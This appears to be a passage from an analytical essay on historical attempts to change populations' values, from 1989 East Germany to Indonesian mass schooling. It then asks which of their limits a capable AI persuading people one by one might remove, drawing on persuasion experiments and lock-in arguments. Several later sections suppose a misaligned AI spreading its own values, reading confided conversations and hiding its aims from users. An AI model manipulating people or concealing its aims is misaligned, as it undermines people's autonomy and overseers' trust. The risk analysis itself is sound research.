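| Threshold after (%) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

At first only person 1 protests, which is 10 per cent of the population. Everyone else will join only once at least 20 per cent are protesting. Then something, such as an insult from an official, lowers person 2's threshold from 20 to 10 per cent. Person 2 joins, which makes 20 per cent and is enough for person 3. Person 3 brings the total to 30 per cent, which is enough for person 4, and so on up to person 9. Only person 10, a firm supporter of the government, stays at home. A small change in one person's threshold has raised the number of protesters from one to nine.

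If person 3's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the same insult would have produced only two protesters. Before the insult, the two societies would have looked the same, because each had a single protester.

### 1989

Events in East Germany followed this pattern closely. Mikhail Gorbachev had signalled that Soviet troops would not rescue Eastern Europe's communist governments, which made protest less dangerous throughout the region. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces did not shoot. By the end of the month some 300,000 were marching there, and on 9 November the government opened the Berlin Wall. In Romania the turning point was a rally that Nicolae Ceaușescu had called to show that he had popular support. Part of the crowd began to jeer, and he fled the capital the next day.

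Few people had expected this. A few months after the Wall opened, the Allensbach institute asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. About three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5 per cent said they had expected it. People tend to exaggerate how well they foresaw a great event, so the true surprise was probably even greater.

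Kuran argues that East Europeans had misled everyone, including themselves and their governments, about the chances of a successful uprising. A ruler who punishes criticism hears less of it and cannot easily tell believers from people who are pretending. In May 1989 East German officials announced that nearly 99 per cent of voters had approved the official candidates in local elections. They had rigged the count, but they would have learned little even from an honest one, because voters who used the polling booth to cross out names drew attention to themselves.

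A government can recover some of this knowledge. East Germany's official youth researchers used anonymous questionnaires, and the secret police collected reports from a huge network of informers. Both could find discontent. But to predict a revolt, the government would also have needed to know how many other protesters each person was waiting for, and people may not know that about themselves until they have to decide whether to join. These thresholds also help explain why the displays of power that Huang studied can deter protest.

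According to The New York Review of Books, whose reviewer disagrees with him, the historian Stephen Kotkin gives the crowds less credit, sees 1989 mainly as a collapse of the communist establishment, and calls East Germany "a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run". His view may be closer to the crowd explanation than it looks, because depositors in a bank run also hurry to act when they see others doing so. Officials also have thresholds for abandoning a government, since a policeman who expects it to fall has good reason not to shoot.

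The more serious problem with Kuran's theory is that it's hard to test, because nobody can observe thresholds in advance and almost any sudden revolution fits it afterwards. The theory explains why outward conformity can collapse in weeks, but it explains little about values. In the ten-person example, nine people can end up in the street without anyone changing their view of what is good. East Germans got rid of their government in 1989, but years later many still thought the state should provide for everyone.

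### The ban on German in Ohio and Indiana

Pressure can fail to persuade people, as in Kuran's theory, but it can also strengthen the values it was supposed to remove. The best-known statistical evidence for this kind of backlash comes from the United States. In 1900, German immigrants and their children made up more than 10 per cent of the American population. They were doing well, other Americans mostly thought highly of them, and many of their children went to church schools or bilingual public schools that taught partly in German. The United States went to war with Germany in 1917, and over the next six years 23 states restricted the use of foreign languages in elementary schools. In 1919, Ohio and Indiana specifically banned German from both public and private schools.

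In *Backlash*, a 2016 working paper whose final version appeared in 2020, Fouka tested how the ban affected the children. She started with 30,987 American-born men with German parents who were living in 1920 in counties along the borders separating Ohio and Indiana, which had the ban, from Michigan and Kentucky, which did not. She found 14,593 of them in the 1930 or 1940 census and compared those young enough to have been in school under the ban with older men, on both sides of the border. Cantoni and colleagues used the same method to study China's textbooks.

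The ban seems to have made these men more German. They gave their children more distinctively German names, a shift about as large as choosing Adelbert instead of Ted. They were also less likely to volunteer for the US Army in the Second World War, when serving meant, for many, fighting their parents' country. Fouka used enlistment records to separate volunteers from conscripts. Volunteers made up about 13 per cent of the younger men who enlisted, and the ban lowered that share by 7 to 9 percentage points.

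The evidence on marriage is weaker. Fouka estimated that the ban made men 6 to 9 points more likely to marry within their own ethnic group, but without adjusting for the number of possible German partners, she estimated an effect in the opposite direction. Warren, in *English-Only Education and Immigrant Integration*, puts the effect on marriage at only about 1 point, on a base of 40 per cent, apparently from another version of the study. His figure for volunteering, about 10 points, is close to hers.

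Parents and churches appear to have made up for what the schools no longer taught. Attendance at Lutheran Sunday schools rose after the ban, according to Fouka and Reich. The backlash was stronger in counties with more Lutherans, whose church had long favoured teaching in German. It was also stronger where Germans were a smaller minority, as Bisin and Verdier's model predicts. Among men with only one German parent, the effect was weaker or reversed.

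Wartime hostility to Germans, rather than the language law, might have caused the backlash. Fouka replies that Michigan had about as intense a campaign against German as Ohio, and that chance largely decided which states passed a ban. She adds that hostility peaked during and just after the war, when the older men in her sample were looking for wives, so it should have affected their marriages at least as much as younger men's. These are reasonable answers, but with only two states on each side of the comparison, something else that happened in Ohio and Indiana could still explain part of the result.

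Such laws did not usually cause a backlash. Warren compares Fouka's paper with one by Adriana Lleras-Muney and Allison Shertzer, who studied English-only laws across the country and all immigrant children who spoke another language at home. On average, the laws hardly affected whether these children learned English, stayed in school or served in the army. Most immigrant children were quickly becoming American without the laws. The laws did improve English literacy among children in city centres and children whose parents could not read or speak English. The backlash may therefore have been limited to a group that the law had insulted by name and that had churches ready to respond.

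### Mass schooling in Indonesia

Indonesia's government tried to change values on a much larger scale. President Suharto, who took power in the late 1960s, saw organised Islam as a rival. Between 1973 and 1980 his government used oil money to build more than 61,000 public primary schools. The schools taught a single national curriculum in Indonesian, which most families did not speak at home, and promoted Pancasila, a state ideology meant to unite people of every religion. Some preachers told parents to keep their children away and turned the schools' official initials into a phrase meaning "school in hell".

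Earlier research had shown that the programme increased schooling. In *Religion, Education, and the State*, Bazzi, Hilmy and Marx (2025) asked whether it also achieved its ideological goals. They compared districts that got many new schools with districts that got few, and people aged 2 to 6 in 1974 with people aged 12 to 17, who were too old to benefit. The government had built more schools where enrolment was lower, and these places often had many Islamic schools, so the researchers adjusted for earlier enrolment and the number of existing Islamic schools.

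Religious leaders responded by building their own schools. After a village got a public primary school, new Islamic primary schools opened there at about twice the usual rate for six years. Muslims paid for them through religious endowments and donations, and a 280 per cent jump in the price of rice in 1973 gave many landowners more to donate. The Islamic schools kept their religious focus rather than imitating state schools to attract pupils. In districts with many new public schools, the Islamic ones founded after 1972 seem, if anything, to give more class time to religion today.

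The public schools drew children away from Islamic primary schools, but they also produced many pupils who wanted to go on to secondary school. When oil prices fell in the early 1980s, the government could not afford enough public secondary schools, and Islamic ones took many of these pupils. In 1982 the government introduced a standard school uniform that in effect banned the Islamic veil from public schools. Afterwards, girls in particular turned to Islamic schools.

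The table shows the estimated effect of one extra public school per 1,000 children:

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Finishing one's education in an Islamic primary school | About 7% less likely |
| Finishing one's education in an Islamic school of any level | About 5% more likely |
| Index of seven religious practices, such as daily prayer and fasting (2008) | 19% higher |
| Support for Pancasila | No measurable change |
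| Speaking Indonesian at home | No measurable change overall, slightly lower among Muslims |
| Vote for Suharto's party, 1971 to 1977 | 2.5 percentage points lower |

People exposed to the programme were also more likely to read Arabic, and so were their children, including some who had never attended an Islamic school. Greater piety did not bring more support for Islamist politics, though the estimates for this are imprecise.

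The increase in Islamic schooling looks too small to explain the increase in piety. Only about 3 per cent of survey respondents had finished their education in an Islamic school, so a 5 per cent rise in that share is less than 0.2 percentage points. The real increase was probably larger, because the survey misses pupils who later moved to a public school, pupils at boarding schools, and public school pupils who studied the Koran in the afternoon. Bazzi and colleagues suggest that pupils at public schools also became more religious through their parents, their neighbours and the afternoon classes.

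The fall in the government's vote can't have come from the pupils, because the first of them did not vote until 1987. Adults must have been reacting to the schools, or to something else in the same districts. Suharto's party had run in only one earlier election, so it is hard to rule out that its support was already slipping there. None of his elections were fully free, either.

Resentment is only part of the explanation. The government also created a demand for education that it could not meet, and its rivals met it. Even a family that did not oppose Suharto might have sent a daughter to an Islamic secondary school because there was no other nearby.

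More schooling doesn't usually make people more religious. Bazzi and colleagues list studies in which education weakened religious practice, including some from Germany and Turkey. But Fouka and Reich describe another Turkish study, in which a secular school reform strengthened the religious identity of children from religious families. The effect of secular schooling evidently depends on who the pupils are and what else is available to them.

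### Where similar pressure worked

France used much the same tool and succeeded. A law of 1833 required communes with more than 500 inhabitants to maintain a primary school, half a century before schooling became compulsory. Fouka and Reich describe how Guillaume Blanc and Masahiro Kubo used this cut-off to compare places of similar size with and without the obligation. The schools spread French at the expense of local languages and strengthened national identity, an effect still visible in the second half of the twentieth century. *State Building in a Diverse Society* finds that Tanzania's schools after independence also lastingly strengthened national identity, but did not increase trust between ethnic groups and made people less inclined to hold their government to account.

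In *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash*, Fouka (2023) reviewed cases in which state pressure succeeded, failed or backfired. She concluded that pressure is more likely to work when people can realistically become what the state wants, gain a lot by doing so, and face strict penalties if they refuse.

These cases differ most clearly in what people stood to gain by complying. A French villager who learned French could get a government job, and Blanc and Kubo found larger effects where the benefits of schooling were greater. German-Americans were already doing well and had little to gain from losing their German lessons. In Indonesia, public schooling had benefits, but pupils could continue at an Islamic school and keep many of them without accepting the state's values.

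Cultural distance matters in some places, but it explains less than one might expect. Schuabb (2025), in *Once Welcomed, Then Scapegoated*, found that a Brazilian campaign to assimilate immigrants reduced the education of those who were at school during it and also harmed their children. The size of the harm depended on how culturally close each group was to other Brazilians. But Fouka chose to study German-Americans partly because they were so close to the majority that assimilation should have been easy, and the ban still backfired.

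A well-organised rival to the state seems to matter more. German-Americans had the Lutheran Church, and Indonesian Muslims had schools with land and income that the state did not control. The Catholic Church could have been such a rival in France. Blanc and Kubo found that French state schooling had a larger effect where most local clergy had sworn loyalty to the state during the Revolution.

Strict penalties are the hardest of Fouka's three conditions to judge. American courts ended the language bans after four years, so families did not have to resist for long. But Prussia punished Polish families who resisted its German-language schools, and Fouka counts that case as a backlash too.

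## Which limits on past projects would a capable AI remove?

Parents and religious organisations with their own schools limited what Indonesia's government and the American states that banned German could achieve. Other rulers had too few teachers, or badly misjudged what their subjects thought. The table lists six limits that recur in these histories, and how an AI that could talk with each person separately might loosen them.

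| Limit | Example | How AI might loosen it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message for everyone | Nazi radio | It answers each person's objections | Good for single opinions |
| Few or unconvinced teachers, priests and officials | Protestant clergy in Ireland | One system can teach millions at once | Good for text chats between strangers |
| Rulers who could not learn what people thought | East Germany in 1989 | People confide in it | Indirect |
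| Parents | Japan's hidden Christians | It talks to children at home | Indirect |
| Rival sources | The Catholic Church in Poland | It becomes the main source of answers | Indirect |
| Doctrine that daily life contradicted | The late Soviet Union | It explains the contradictions away | Weak |

### Does better targeting help?

Nazi radio gave every listener the same message, and it seems to have backfired in towns with little history of anti-Semitism. An AI could tailor its message to each person. Many warnings about AI persuasion assume this would be its main advantage, especially if it knew a lot about the person.

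*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The models were instructed to argue for one side, and the statements covered 707 issues in areas such as housing, immigration and healthcare. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

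To personalise the conversations, the researchers gave some models the participant's first rating and written reasons for it. In more elaborate versions they also used nine facts about the person, such as age, gender and party, to train the model or to select its replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of roughly 9, and no method added more than 1 point. Several other changes added more:

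| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Having a second model pick the most promising reply (open models only) | 2.3 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |

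The models persuaded people best when they filled their replies with factual claims. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds, worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. An automated fact-checker rated 81 per cent of all the claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. A model told to make things up was no more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

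These results count against targeting as AI's main strength, but they test a fairly weak form of it. The models had a short written statement and a few facts, while an assistant that someone has used for years would have far more. Models without any personal information could also respond to whatever the participant typed, so the experiments measured only the benefit of knowing things beforehand. An operator could also use targeting to leave some people alone, which the experiments didn't test because they tried to persuade everybody. Nazi radio, for example, might have done better if it hadn't reached the towns it put off.

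Research from 2026 has not overturned the finding. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, since messages matched to people's personality or values can beat generic ones, while other large studies find little benefit over a strong generic prompt. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots had summaries of earlier conversations, and others had a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice, which might matter more over a longer period. But the chatbots weren't trying to win anyone over to a doctrine.

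### From a shifted opinion to a changed value

Between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after the 2025 conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after conversations that had typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

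Even the full 12.9 points would not amount to a change in values. Someone may come to support a housing policy because an AI told them it would lower rents, without changing their view of what people owe one another. A change in values should also affect their answers to other questions and their behaviour months later. One of the 2026 experiments came closer to testing this by asking people to donate money. After talking to an AI, they gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered them another £1 and could no longer detect any effect.

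In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 participants in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were on a 9-point scale. In one, a manager promoted a relative who had performed poorly. A chatbot then argued for a stricter or more lenient view of four of these acts. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and was 7.0 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, which it did with only 26 participants, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later.

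This is weak evidence of changed values. Participants re-rated acts they had already discussed, so the study can't show whether they would judge similar acts differently. Their views on punishment changed little and inconsistently. The chatbot nearly always argued for ratings closer to the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way when people rate again, even without persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out as the explanation. The control scenarios don't help much in testing it, because their average rating was close to the middle from the start.

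AI may also shift values without any attempt to persuade. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people thought through a decision with an AI instructed to leave the recommendation to them. Their priorities shifted towards personal concerns about as much as priorities shift in experiments designed to influence values, but the effect was temporary.

Amodei warned about an AI that influences a person for years, and nobody has tested that. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a four-week trial with at least five minutes of conversation a day. The paper reports that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it, but those were preferences about whether to turn to an AI or a person. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of repeated persuasive conversations, cites evidence that repetition probably affects some people more than others.

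The total effect of repeated conversations depends on whether their individual effects add up. If each one moved someone a lasting 1.9 points toward the AI's position, ten conversations on the same issue could move them 19 points, but if each one only renewed the same effect, ten might do little more than one. A trial lasting years would need a comparison group of people who stayed away from AI, and such people are getting harder to find.

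### Too few teachers, or teachers who didn't believe it

Past projects needed people who were able and willing to teach the new values. Ireland's Protestant church had few ministers who could preach in Irish, and some Russian teachers now use the patriotic lesson to teach extra maths. AI would loosen this limit more than any of the others. One system can hold millions of conversations at once in many languages, and it will deliver the lesson its operator wants unless its makers have trained it to refuse. A misaligned AI pursuing its own aims would not need to recruit anyone to spread its values.

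A capable AI would also argue better than most of the people it replaced. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to say whether AI or humans were more persuasive overall, but the 2026 experiments used newer models and much stronger human opponents. AI moved people's opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. After eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, the debaters reached 9.7.

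The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of checkable claims it made, about 37 per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that the AI won by telling people more rather than by understanding them better, which fits the weak results for personalisation.

However, these persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and all the conversations were in writing. A village priest, a favourite teacher or a cellmate in the Peking prison may have an influence that a stranger lacks, however many facts the stranger knows. It is still unclear whether people would come to trust an AI in the same way.

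China's government already regulates what AI may teach. Since August 2023 it has required generative AI services open to the public to uphold core socialist values, an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony. Further rules for AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that neither the companions' content nor their training data may violate these values. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launching a service. The government has more control over what is taught this way, because a ministry can test a chatbot before anyone uses it but could never inspect what every teacher said in class. There is no evidence yet of what users take from it.

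### Finding out what people think

East Germany's leaders could not tell how many of their citizens were only pretending to support them. People who hide their opinions from officials may reveal them to a chatbot. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 68 per cent had asked AI for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion. In a separate survey in 11 countries by the youth organisation Young Life, most of the young people with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026).

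A ruler who could read such conversations would know far more than the East German secret police learned from its informers, and a misaligned AI would have direct access to them. But people confide in a chatbot partly because they don't expect officials to be listening. If Iranians thought the government read their chats, many would be as guarded as they are with an interviewer at the door. Others might not bother to be guarded, like the Beijing students who knew researchers could see their browsing. China's companion rules require a user's consent before a provider shares conversations with anyone else, except where the law provides otherwise.

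Neither the surveys of who uses AI nor the persuasion experiments tested whether an AI can tell a sincere answer from a guarded one. People's thresholds for joining a revolt would be even harder to learn. Letting an AI share what it learned could also be risky for a ruler, because telling users how many of their neighbours secretly agreed with them might set off the revolt.

### Parents

Japan's hidden Christians taught their children prayers at home, where officials could not listen. An AI on a child's phone would be in the home too, and could answer questions that the child used to ask a parent, or contradict the parent's answer. In the earlier illustration of a state that controls everything outside the home, dissent faded much faster when parents persuaded only half their children, so an AI could have a large effect over time without winning every argument.

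The evidence so far does not show that AI is replacing families or friends. In the Gallup survey, about 93 per cent of respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI made them lonelier, or something else explained both. About 20 per cent of young people in the United States, Canada and the UK used AI daily, compared with almost 40 per cent in Brazil. The survey started at age 15, so it missed the years when parents probably have the most influence.

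Experiments give some warning signs. Akbulut and colleagues cite studies in which flattering advice from AI made people less considerate in conflicts, and longer use of AI made them less satisfied with human company. Their own study found that asking AI for advice can affect how willing people say they are to ask other people.

For now, China's rules on AI companions protect parents' influence in some ways. They ban virtual partners and virtual family members for everyone under 18, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other companions. Parents must be able to see summaries of their child's use and block particular characters. The rules also forbid companies to design companions that replace real relationships or control users' psychology. But they don't apply to educational services, including AI tutors, which a government might find more useful for teaching doctrine.

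Parents could also use AI. An AI that knew the creed and the prayers could have helped Soviet believers who had lost their priests, if they could get an AI the state did not control.

### Rival sources

Poland's Catholic Church gave people an alternative to the communist government's message. AI would not by itself have silenced the Church, but it could make people less likely to look for alternatives. In the Gallup survey, 82 per cent had used AI to look up information. A person who gets most answers from one assistant may not notice what it leaves out, just as the Beijing students could not fully correct for censored news.

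People can also ask a second assistant, and AI trained in another country might tell them what their own government hides. The persuasion experiments can't show how much a second source would help, because each participant heard from only one persuader at a time. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that even if both sides of a contest had equally good AI, the companies that build it would have power over the outcome, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

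AI would therefore remove this limit only if somebody controlled most of the systems that people use, or if those systems shared the same aims. A government can try to gain that control by licensing some systems and blocking the rest. The systems could come to share aims without any government's involvement, for example if most assistants were copies of one misaligned model.

### Doctrine and daily life

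By the late 1970s Soviet citizens could compare official promises with what they saw in the shops. An AI could have offered each of them an explanation, such as sabotage abroad or a bad harvest, and answered every follow-up question. People are poor at spotting false claims in conversation. In the 2026 experiments, participants were about as likely to think their partner had lied or made things up whether few or many of the partner's claims were false. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones.

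But those claims were about matters such as government policy, which participants could not check from their own experience the way a shopper can see an empty shelf. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about this limit, which better arguments would probably loosen least. A very capable AI might instead get around it by making daily life match the doctrine. East Germany did this in part by providing jobs and pensions, and an AI that ran much of an economy could do the same. There is no evidence yet on whether this would work.

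### When public opinion becomes a choice

If AI did make persuasion much cheaper, those who control it would have to decide what they wanted the public to think. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models this decision. In each period, a ruling elite chooses between two policies and needs majority support for its choice. Its preferred policy depends on circumstances, which may change by the next period. The elite can pay to move public support in either direction, and larger shifts cost disproportionately more. Opinion then stays where the elite left it until someone pays to move it again.

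Let p be the share of people who support the first policy now, and p′ the share the elite chooses to create. In each period it maximises

u − c(p′ − p) + β[πV₁(p′) + (1 − π)V₀(p′)]

Here u is the benefit of getting its preferred policy (zero if it fails), c is the cost of moving opinion, and π is the chance that it will want the first policy next time. V₁ is what the next period will be worth to it if it then wants the first policy, V₀ is the same for the second policy, and β is how much it cares about the future.

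Suppose that moving opinion by x percentage points costs x² units, that getting its preferred policy is worth 400 units to the elite, and that the elite cares equally about this period and the next, which is the last. The elite now wants the first policy, which 65 per cent of people support, but there is an even chance that it will want the second policy in the next period.

| Support it chooses now | Cost now | Expected cost next time | Total |
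|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (no change) | 0 | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| 60% | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 50% | 225 | 0 | 225 |

The elite does best by spending 25 units to reduce support for a policy it currently likes, because public opinion is cheaper to reverse later if it is more evenly divided. Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull". If 80 per cent supported the policy, changing their minds would cost too much, so the elite would not try. If persuasion cost a quarter as much, the elite would do better to reduce support from 80 to 70 per cent.

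The result is less clear when two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. Each still benefits from a public that is easy to persuade, but so does its rival. Each may therefore push opinion far enough to one side that the other would find it too hard to reverse. In that case, easier persuasion could increase agreement rather than reduce it, and nearly lock opinion in place.

The model describes what elites would want and assumes they can get it by paying. Nobody in it resists, so it has no equivalent of the German-American or Indonesian backlash, and opinion is equally easy to move in either direction. It also deals with support for policies, which can change while values stay the same. The communists and the Spanish crown wanted nearly everyone to hold the right values permanently, but Kunievsky's single elite wants a public whose opinion it can reverse cheaply. If that elite's aims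 never changed, it would have no reason to keep people divided, but it would stop persuading them once it had a majority.

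## How far can past failures be read as evidence about such an AI?

Kunievsky's elite can move public opinion as far as it is willing to pay for. Real rulers could not. The Spanish crown, Japan's shoguns and the Soviet Communist Party controlled public life for generations, and many of their subjects still did not come to value what the authorities wanted. One might infer that an AI would fail too. That inference rests on three assumptions:

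- The failures that historians know about are typical of such projects.
- The causes of those failures would also hold back an AI.
- An AI would need what the rulers wanted, which was conversion.

### Grounds for reassurance

Values have been hard to change even where the authorities controlled almost everything. China's thought-reform prisons made very few lasting converts among Westerners, although interrogators learned each prisoner's life in detail from his confessions. Knowing a person well was evidently not enough. But the most skilled staff had nearly all the successes, so skill made some difference, and an AI might be far more skilled.

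Persuasion may also have a limit that extra skill doesn't raise. In an earlier study, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues showed about 26,000 Americans political messages from 24 language models. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. That limit seems to apply mainly to short messages, because an AI that could hold a conversation later outdid champion debaters. But most of its effect was gone within 5 to 10 months, so any limit may be on how long a change lasts.

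Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who doubt that AI will transform society quickly, expect a different limit. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a response on the forum LessWrong, argues that evidence is already proving this wrong. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponent, was usually more persuasive than people in one-to-one debates. But the experiment measured changes in opinion, and the prediction is about actions. The prediction may also not cover the danger, because people whose values have changed no longer think that acting on their new values is against their interests.

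Mercier's theory implies that people would discount what an AI said if they distrusted it. Just knowing that a message comes from an AI doesn't seem to have this effect. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about policy, telling some that an AI had written them and others that a human expert had. Nearly everyone believed what they were told, but it made no measurable difference to how much the messages persuaded them. These people had no reason to think the AI was hostile, though. People would probably be much more suspicious of an AI they knew was pursuing its own aims, so such an AI would have a reason to hide those aims.

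Rival AIs could help people resist by pointing out what the first one gets wrong or leaves out. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor more generally prefer defences spread across society to a single chokepoint. But rivals only help people who consult them, and most of the Beijing students ignored foreign news until researchers paid them to read it.

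### Successes that stopped looking like projects

In the late eighth century Charlemagne conquered the Saxons of northern Germany and made refusing baptism punishable by death. In 962 a Saxon king, Otto I, became emperor in Rome, and a few years later he founded an archbishopric at Magdeburg to help convert the Slavs. Few people today would think of Saxon Christianity as the result of a project to remake people's values, because to later Saxons it was simply their religion. Successful projects are easier to overlook because their results become tradition, whereas failed ones leave trials, revolts and petitions for historians to study.

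This can make the success rate look much lower than it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rulers attempted 100 projects and 40 succeeded. If historians recognise nine in ten of the failures as projects but only one in four of the successes, they will know of 54 failures and 10 successes. The success rate will look like 16 per cent instead of 40.

The distortion is greater still because the best data come from regimes that have fallen. Nobody has been able to survey North Koreans freely, for example.

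The philosopher William MacAskill gives examples of successful purges in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and repeats them in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). One is the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, by MacAskill's figure, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

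The Cathars are a poor example of persuasion, since a sect can disappear without most of its members changing their minds. Saxony's conversion also took generations. Rulers sometimes get credit for changes that would have happened anyway, as the communists did for part of the decline in churchgoing, so some apparent successes shouldn't count. The selection argument is therefore a good reason to distrust any success rate taken from history, but it doesn't show that an AI would succeed. Cases such as Protestant England and the French village schools do show that whole populations can change.

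### Would more time have helped?

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that twentieth-century totalitarian governments needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power. He thinks most of it was meant to turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants. In a 2005 preview of the chapter, published on Econlib, he asks whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler lost a war, and after Stalin and Mao died, their successors relaxed the terror.

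Caplan sees succession as the weak point of totalitarian regimes. A regime that competes with freer countries falls behind unless it lets its future leaders learn about them, and what they learn can weaken their commitment. He therefore worries most about a world government, which would have no freer rivals, and about any technology that solves succession. In a later post on Econlib (2008), he gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last a thousand or more. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, though both figures are close to guesswork.

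MacAskill also thinks that values can become fixed. He compares ancient China, where many schools of thought competed, to molten glass that had cooled by the time of the Song dynasty, and he expects AI to be the key technology for locking in values in future. The philosopher Eric Schliesser objects in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) that the schools competed during a time of warring states. He argues that values stay varied when no empire controls everything, and that MacAskill pays too little attention to institutions. His view is close to Caplan's worry about a single world power.

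Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the technical case that AGI could preserve a goal in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. It would not age, and it could store exact copies of itself in many places. If later versions disagreed about the original goal, they could restart the first version and ask it. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

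In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Cities, firms and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. Exact copies partly answer this objection, because an AI could be restarted with its original values, while a nation can't restart its founders. But a misaligned AI might fail to pass its values to a more capable successor, just as its makers failed to give it the aims they intended. If it kept relying on the old version, it might lose to AIs that changed. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weak points of that argument in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*.

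An everlasting ruler would not necessarily have a converted population, either. Finnveden and colleagues define global value lock-in by the values of powerful actors, so it could happen without any change in what everyone else values. And many earlier projects were visibly failing while their sponsors were still in control:

| Project | Evidence of failure | Sponsor still in control? |
|---|---|---|
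| Converting Valencia's Muslims | The great majority stayed loyal to Islam until the expulsion | Yes |
| Removing Christianity from Urakami | Villagers told a French priest of their faith in 1865 | Yes |
| Making the Soviet Union godless | 56 per cent of adults called themselves believers in 1937 | Yes |
| Making Soviet citizens put the collective first | Theft from work was common in the late Soviet period | Yes |
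| Winning Iranians over to clerical rule | Most people in a leaked survey wanted religion separate from the state | Yes |
| Making East Germans loyal to the party | The renamed party won about 16 per cent in March 1990 | No |
| Spreading Nazi racial doctrine | Anti-Semitism faded over the generations after 1945 | No |

The fall of a regime partly explains why its values didn't last, but it doesn't explain most of people's lack of belief in them. Soviet conviction seems to have weakened the longer the party ruled. More time might have mattered most in Nazi Germany, because twelve years barely covered one generation's schooling.

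### Waiting for new generations

MacAskill calls death a natural brake on the persistence of values, because even a committed generation is replaced by people who may disagree. An AI that didn't age could benefit from this turnover by ignoring the adults, concentrating on the young and waiting for the adults to die.

Suppose everyone lives to 80, there are equal numbers of people at each age, and no adult changes their mind. At first, 10 per cent of adults hold the value the AI is trying to spread. From then on, 70 per cent of those who turn 20 hold it.

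| Years later | Adults who hold the new value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 20 | 30% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 60 | 70% |

Much of the change in West German values after 1945 came from younger generations replacing older ones, so a population's values can change this way. The hard part is reaching 70 per cent of the young, because parents interfere and children raised on a doctrine may turn against it, as many young Russians did around 1991. An AI would also have to stay in use for decades, but companies now replace their models often.

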